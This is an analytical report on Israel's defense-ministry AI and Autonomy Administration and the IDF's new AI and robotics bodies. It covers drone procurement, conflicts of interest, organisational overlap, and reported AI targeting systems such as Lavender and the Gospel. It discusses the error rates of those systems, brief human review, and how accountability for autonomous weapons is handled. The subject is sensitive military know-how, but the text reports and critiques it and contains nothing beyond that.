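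In September 2026 Israel chose two funds, Adir Capital and SLING Capital, to raise capital for defense companies and startups in a state-backed scheme, according to CTech's *Defense Technology*. Private investors are to provide some of the money.

Digital Bat fits Baram's wish for more suppliers, but it fits less well with the "long-term contracts that provide certainty" he also offered the chief executives in August. A startup that hires staff and orders parts for an exclusive contract takes a risk if the ministry can bring in a competitor two weeks later. The FPV tenders point to a similar problem with price. A very low price saves money now but can leave fewer companies willing to bid next time.

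### New firms and foreign owners

Kela was two years old when it won its part of Digital Bat. A company that young has little record of manufacturing products by the thousands, which strengthens the security sources' argument for another supplier. Startups may also depend on export income that the ministry cannot guarantee. Robotican's chief executive told Rubin that Spain had paused its contract with the company during the war in Gaza, although he said other foreign deals were increasing.

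Baram told the chief executives that Israel could not let its operational capability depend on "a supply chain we do not control". But several of the startups have strong American ties. XTEND is now headquartered in Tampa, Florida, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kela has the exclusive right to sell an American company's autonomous aircraft to the IDF, according to Globes' *Israeli defense-tech co Kela teams with Starling on drones*. In May 2026, Kela was raising $200 million with backing from the American investors Bill Ackman and Eric Schmidt.

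Ondas raises a more specific concern because it received about $1 billion in late 2025 from an investor it declines to name. It is also trying to take control of mPrest, which makes the command-and-control system for Iron Dome, Israel's short-range air defense. CTech reported that the ministry has delayed the deal while reviewing it, whereas The Jerusalem Post reported that the ministry had blocked it. In either case, the ministry accepted Ondas as a drone supplier while the mPrest deal was still unresolved. These decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because one of several drone suppliers would be easier to replace than the company that makes Iron Dome's control system.

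### Officials who move to suppliers

Brigadier General Yehuda Elmakias (spelled Almakias in some sources) headed MAFAT's research and development department when it bought Elbit's drones. He still appears with that title, next to Gold and Zamir, in a photograph in Lappin's article on the administration's launch. In August 2026 he was about to join Ondas as a vice president, according to CTech's *Israel selects Ondas to build “Digital Bat” low-cost attack drones*.

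The news came within days of Ondas's announcement about Digital Bat. David Barnea, the former head of the Mossad intelligence agency, had joined Ondas the week before, two months after leaving the agency. The company had also hired Yoav Har Even, a former chief executive of Rafael.

A company that employs MAFAT's former head of research and development gains someone who knows what the army needs and how the ministry chooses. This could help it build better products, but competitors may suspect that it also gets favorable treatment. CTech does not allege that Elmakias influenced the tender. It is not publicly known when he left the ministry, when he began talking to Ondas, or whether he had to observe a waiting period. CTech's articles include no reply from him.

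Like Ondas, Kela is in the program and has such a connection. One of its founders, Alon Dror, is also a former senior member of MAFAT.

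## How the administration fits with the IDF's use of AI

The ministry can develop and buy robots, but the IDF has to put them into service. Broadly, the administration develops systems, the IDF's Planning Directorate sets priorities, and the service branches and technology units deploy and operate the systems. But several IDF bodies also write AI software or buy robots themselves, and the IDF has been creating more such bodies since 2025.

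### Who sets priorities and who operates

The Planning Directorate's role is the hardest to document. Sarig mentioned contact with it, and its head, Major General Eyal Harel, stands beside the ministry's leaders in a photograph in Lappin's article on the administration's launch. *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF plans to put a new Space Brigade inside the directorate, where the brigade will combine technological development, operational requirements and long-term planning. There is no public example of the directorate ranking the administration's projects, so its power over them is inferred from its general job.

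Zamir, now the chief of staff, told the General Staff in August 2026 to plan at least three years ahead and adjust budgets accordingly, The Jerusalem Post reported. Three years is a reasonable planning period for an armored vehicle but a long one for AI software, so such a plan would need to allow for changing requirements.

Combat units are the users of the administration's work. On 9 November 2026 Zamir decided to form two "detection and strike" battalions, one in the Golani infantry brigade and one in the Nahal brigade, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*. They will specialize in drones, robotics, surveillance and precision munitions. The IDF had not settled the details, but battalions like these would be obvious users of the administration's work on ground forces.

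Responsibility for buying is less clear. The Jerusalem Post reported that the robotics unit in the IDF's Technology and Logistics Directorate received orders in the summer of 2026 to increase procurement and to work with the ministry on speeding up development. Zamir also decided to expand the Multidimensional Unit, a force that integrates advanced weapons, so it could serve as a "technological engine" for the whole IDF. Military Intelligence will probably help decide which drones, and how many, a planned corps for countering low-flying drones should buy.

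A company with a new ground robot could therefore take it to the administration, the logistics directorate or the Multidimensional Unit. Some duplication may be useful, since one office can take up a good idea that another rejects. But duplication also increases the chance that two offices will buy robots that cannot exchange data, which is the problem Sarig's shared protocol is meant to solve.

### The army's own AI division

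The administration's software work overlaps most with that of the C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) and Cyber Defense Directorate, which builds and runs the IDF's networks and computer systems. The directorate has created an AI division called Bina (Hebrew for "intelligence"). Bina absorbed most of the directorate's existing AI units, including the computing unit Mamram and an AI center of excellence, and the directorate closed its software unit LOTEM, according to Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*.

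Bina predates 2026, although some accounts from that year present it as part of that year's changes. In the months after the June 2025 war with Iran, Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* described the completed restructuring. The directorate already had a division for information and AI in 2023, when Dolinko and Antebi described it as "new".

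The division develops data, AI and cloud systems for the entire military. One of its projects transcribes radio traffic from tanks, aircraft and ships within seconds. Fabian describes this project as still under development, but Ynetnews reports that brigade commanders can already query the resulting database instead of asking for a status report. Another project is meant to identify casualties faster. The division also has an all-reservist unit, because senior officers noticed during the war that people from technology companies could solve problems soldiers had worked on for months. MAFAT looks for ideas among the same reservists.

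In May 2026 the directorate added a unit called Alumot to bring data and AI tools to soldiers at the front. Major General Aviad Dagan, who commands the directorate, said it would make its capabilities available "to the warriors on the front lines", according to The Jerusalem Post.

This is close to the combined battle picture that the company commander asked the administration for. It would make sense for Bina to build what runs on the army's networks and in its headquarters, and for the administration to build what runs on drones, vehicles and sensors. Most of the known projects fit that division, though Sarig's "ChatGPT of the world of war" would need work from both organizations. Neither has announced such a division.

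The directorate's restructuring created another overlap. A separate force build-up division, led by Brigadier General Yael Grossman, the former head of LOTEM, is responsible for partnerships with the defense industry, as the administration is in AI and autonomy.

### The robotics brigade and the planned branch

On 29 June 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported in a headline that Zamir had said the IDF would set up a robotics and drone corps. On 8 July he told graduates of the National Security College that a General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI would soon be final, according to JNS's *Zamir* (2026). In the same speech he said the IDF was near its minimum necessary size and had to expand its ranks significantly, so he evidently does not expect robots to make up for the shortage of soldiers soon.

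Zamir announced on 8 September that he had finalized the establishment of a branch for unmanned systems and AI and had ordered its inauguration for Hanukkah, according to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026). NEWSru.co.il reported that he had signed the order the week before. The branch is to develop robots for land, sea and air that can work beside crewed forces or carry out missions independently.

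The robotics brigade followed in October. At an appointments meeting, Zamir and his generals chose a brigadier general, identified only as Y., to head it and two officers to run its departments, according to Ben Kimon's Hebrew report for Ynet. The choices still needed the defense minister's approval. The brigade is probably a staff body, though the translation "brigade" may suggest thousands of soldiers with robots. Its head is more senior than the colonel-to-be chosen at the same meeting to command a tank brigade, and it is divided into departments, like the Space Brigade.

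The brigade will belong to the Depth Command. All Israel News reports that Zamir planned to turn it from a corps into a strategic command for Israel's "second circle", meaning threats beyond its immediate borders. That makes the brigade's placement surprising, since most of the ground robots that Sarig described worked in Gaza. The IDF has not explained whether the brigade will join the new branch, form its core or stay separate.

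All this is part of Hoshen, the IDF's multi-year force-building program, which also includes the Space Brigade. Under Hoshen, Zamir wants crewed units to fight alongside unmanned ones. The public reports contain no figure for how much of Hoshen's money will go to robots or AI.

Reports differ on whether the branch already exists. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* reported on 2 November that the IDF "has set up" the branch, in an account of an AI forum where Zamir spoke in Beersheba. Ben Kimon's short Hebrew report of the same speech does not mention the branch. On 2 December Zamir said only that he had already announced the creation of new branches for AI, robotics and space, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. Sky News Arabia reported the same day that efforts to create the unmanned systems branch were continuing.

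The Yeshiva World most likely treated the signed order as the founding, much as some accounts date the administration to its announcement in 2023. The branch therefore had an order and a date but had not formally opened by 2 December. No ceremony had been reported by 5 December, but the IDF's deadline had not yet passed, because Hanukkah in 2026 runs from the evening of 4 December to 12 December.

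| Body | Where it belongs | Task | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Autonomy Administration | Ministry of Defense, in MAFAT | Research, development and force build-up | Open since 31 December 2024 |
| AI division (Bina) | C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate | Data, AI and cloud software for the IDF | Operating since 2025 |
| Robotics brigade | Depth Command | Concentrating work on robotics | Head chosen in October, subject to the minister's approval |
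| Unmanned systems and AI branch | IDF, exact place not public | Robots on land, at sea and in the air | Ordered, inauguration due by 12 December |
| Detection and strike battalions | Golani and Nahal brigades | Using drones, robots and precision weapons | Decided in November, details not final |

The branch's rank is also uncertain. L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch* calls it a fourth branch, which would put it beside the ground forces, the air force and the navy. But in June Walla called it a *heil*, a word Hebrew speakers use for both the air force and smaller bodies such as the Armored Corps. On 2 December Zamir promised that the space branch would eventually get a seat on the General Staff under a major general. The report of the speech includes no such promise for the unmanned systems branch.

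### How the branch and the administration might divide the work

Zamir started both organizations. He became chief of staff on 5 March 2025, nine weeks after the administration opened. The ministry's message of congratulation, *Defense Minister Katz Congratulates Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir on Appointment* (2025), listed the administration among his achievements. He presumably knows what the administration does and would not want to duplicate it.

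However, he has not said publicly how the two will share the work. CTech describes the branch as a further step after the administration and says both are responsible for developing capabilities, but it doesn't distinguish their roles. The official wording doesn't make the division much clearer. The ministry made the administration responsible for "force build-up" as well as research and development, while Zamir said the branch would be responsible for the whole field.

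Under the ministry's usual division of labor, the branch would define what the army needs, pay for it, write doctrine and train operators, while the administration would develop the systems and manage contracts. The administration would then have a single military customer that could choose between requests from different units. It is unclear who does this now. The branch could also require every service to use Sarig's protocol, which the administration probably cannot do alone.

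The arrangement could still go wrong if the branch sets up its own laboratories and hires its own engineers, because it would compete with the administration for the same few specialists. The administration has only about 100 employees, so even a modest number of departures would hurt it. The branch could also add a layer of approval between company commanders and developers, a path Baram is trying to shorten. According to NEWSru.co.il, one purpose of the branch is to speed up development and introduction, and delays would defeat that purpose.

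The branch's role in AI is also unclear, because Bina already develops AI for the whole IDF. The Yeshiva World's report lists the branch and the AI division as separate bodies, which suggests that Bina will stay where it is. The branch might then concentrate on AI for robots, but this is a guess.

### How much of the IDF uses AI

Malca, a former MAFAT official, estimated that AI reached about 30% of IDF systems within a year of the Hamas attack. This is the only public figure for how widely the army uses AI. He gave it in a November 2026 podcast, where he also discussed selling to European armies. He now runs sales and business development at TSG Systems, which makes command-and-control systems, so he has a commercial reason to describe Israeli technology as widely used in combat.

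His examples are more informative than the percentage. During the first year of the war, infantry soldiers received technology adapted from smartphones, commercial drones and AI algorithms. He said his main goal at MAFAT had been to bring mature civilian AI into defense. Adapting existing technology in this way can be much faster than developing a new autonomous vehicle.

The Jerusalem Post's headlines for the interview differ on what the 30% measures. One describes AI as "added to" 30% of systems, which would be an increase on top of the tools the IDF already had. The other describes it as reaching 30%, which would be a total. Malca also did not specify whether he was counting types of system or individual items. If an army had ten types of system and put AI in three of them, AI would be in 30% of types. But if those three were headquarters programs with 10 copies each, and the other seven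 were radios or vehicles with 1,000 copies each, AI would be in 30 of 7,030 items, or about 0.4%.

It is also unclear what Malca meant by AI and whether a trial in one battalion would count. Nobody has published a figure for the period since the administration opened.

### Gospel, Lavender and the administration

The IDF's best-known AI systems help choose targets. The Gospel dates from around 2021 and combines sources such as imagery and intercepted communications to recommend strikes, according to the trade site Autonomy Global's *New AI Division In IDF*. A related tool, Fire Factory, assigns aircraft or unmanned systems to targets that people have already approved, and plans the weapons loads and timing.

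In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Lavender, a machine-learning system, had listed tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to L'Orient Today's summary of the investigation, intelligence sources said that checks on many lower-level targets took a few seconds and sometimes only confirmed that the person was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked when suspects returned home so that the army could strike them there.

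Critics object to the combination of error, speed and civilian harm. The investigation's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, or 1,000 wrong names in a list of 10,000. A reviewer with a few seconds per name cannot catch many of them. Striking suspects at home also endangers their families, even when the name is right.

The IDF disputed this account when it appeared. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. Even if those were the rules, analysts may not have followed them under the pressure of a large air campaign. The sources gave evidence about whether they did, but the sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot check how typical their experience was.

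No public source connects the administration to any of these systems, all of which predate it. L'Orient Today recounts the Lavender investigation in an article about the planned IDF branch, but it does not mention the administration or report that the branch will run Lavender. The administration may since have worked on targeting software in secret, but it is equally possible that Military Intelligence has kept that work to itself.

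The administration's detection software raises some of the same issues at shorter range. It marks an abnormal figure on a street for a soldier, who may have to decide quickly whether to shoot. Sarig plans to get from detection to fire within seconds, which would leave about as little time to check as the investigation's sources described.

### Human control and accountability

Zamir's December 2024 forecast of fully autonomous units that make their own decisions went furthest on autonomy. The Jewish Press quotes him as presenting these units as an alternative to mixed units of soldiers and machines. In CTech's version, they are part of the mixed units, so they would still have soldiers nearby. Neither version specifies which decisions he meant, which could range from choosing a route around a ruined building to opening fire. His more recent phrase, "independent missions", is just as unclear,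 because a robot can go out without soldiers beside it while a distant operator approves every shot.

At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Israel's delegates have opposed a new treaty and argued that the existing law of war is adequate. They hold that human judgment enters at many stages, including design, testing, approval and the decision to deploy a weapon. On that view, a person need not approve each attack. The IDF sets a stricter standard when it defends its targeting systems, saying that an analyst examines every target. An autonomous unit that chose its own targets could meet the standard Israel defends in Geneva but not the IDF's.

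Today's weapons seem to be more conventional. In the same month that MAFAT completed its contracts with Elbit, the company unveiled TerminaThor, a munition that drops up to six small bombs from a drone. Janes understands that a human operator has to be "in the loop", meaning that the weapon cannot attack a target until the person acts. TerminaThor may not have been among the products MAFAT bought, and a manufacturer's design does not bind the administration. Malca doubts that AI will replace commanders' judgment in battle.

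The administration's projects do not appear to have public rules of their own. The law of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, applies to whatever the IDF uses. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of new weapons while developing them, but Israel has not joined it. The ministry may set limits on autonomy in its contracts, but those contracts are mostly secret.

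This matters for accountability because developers make some important choices long before a battle. If the administration's engineers set a detector to raise more alarms, it will miss fewer threats and flag more harmless people. The engineers also decide what the operator sees and how easy it is to reject a recommendation. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for it, but may not know how often the software is wrong. The State Comptroller can audit the ministry and could ask for the software's error rates, although defense audits can remain classified.
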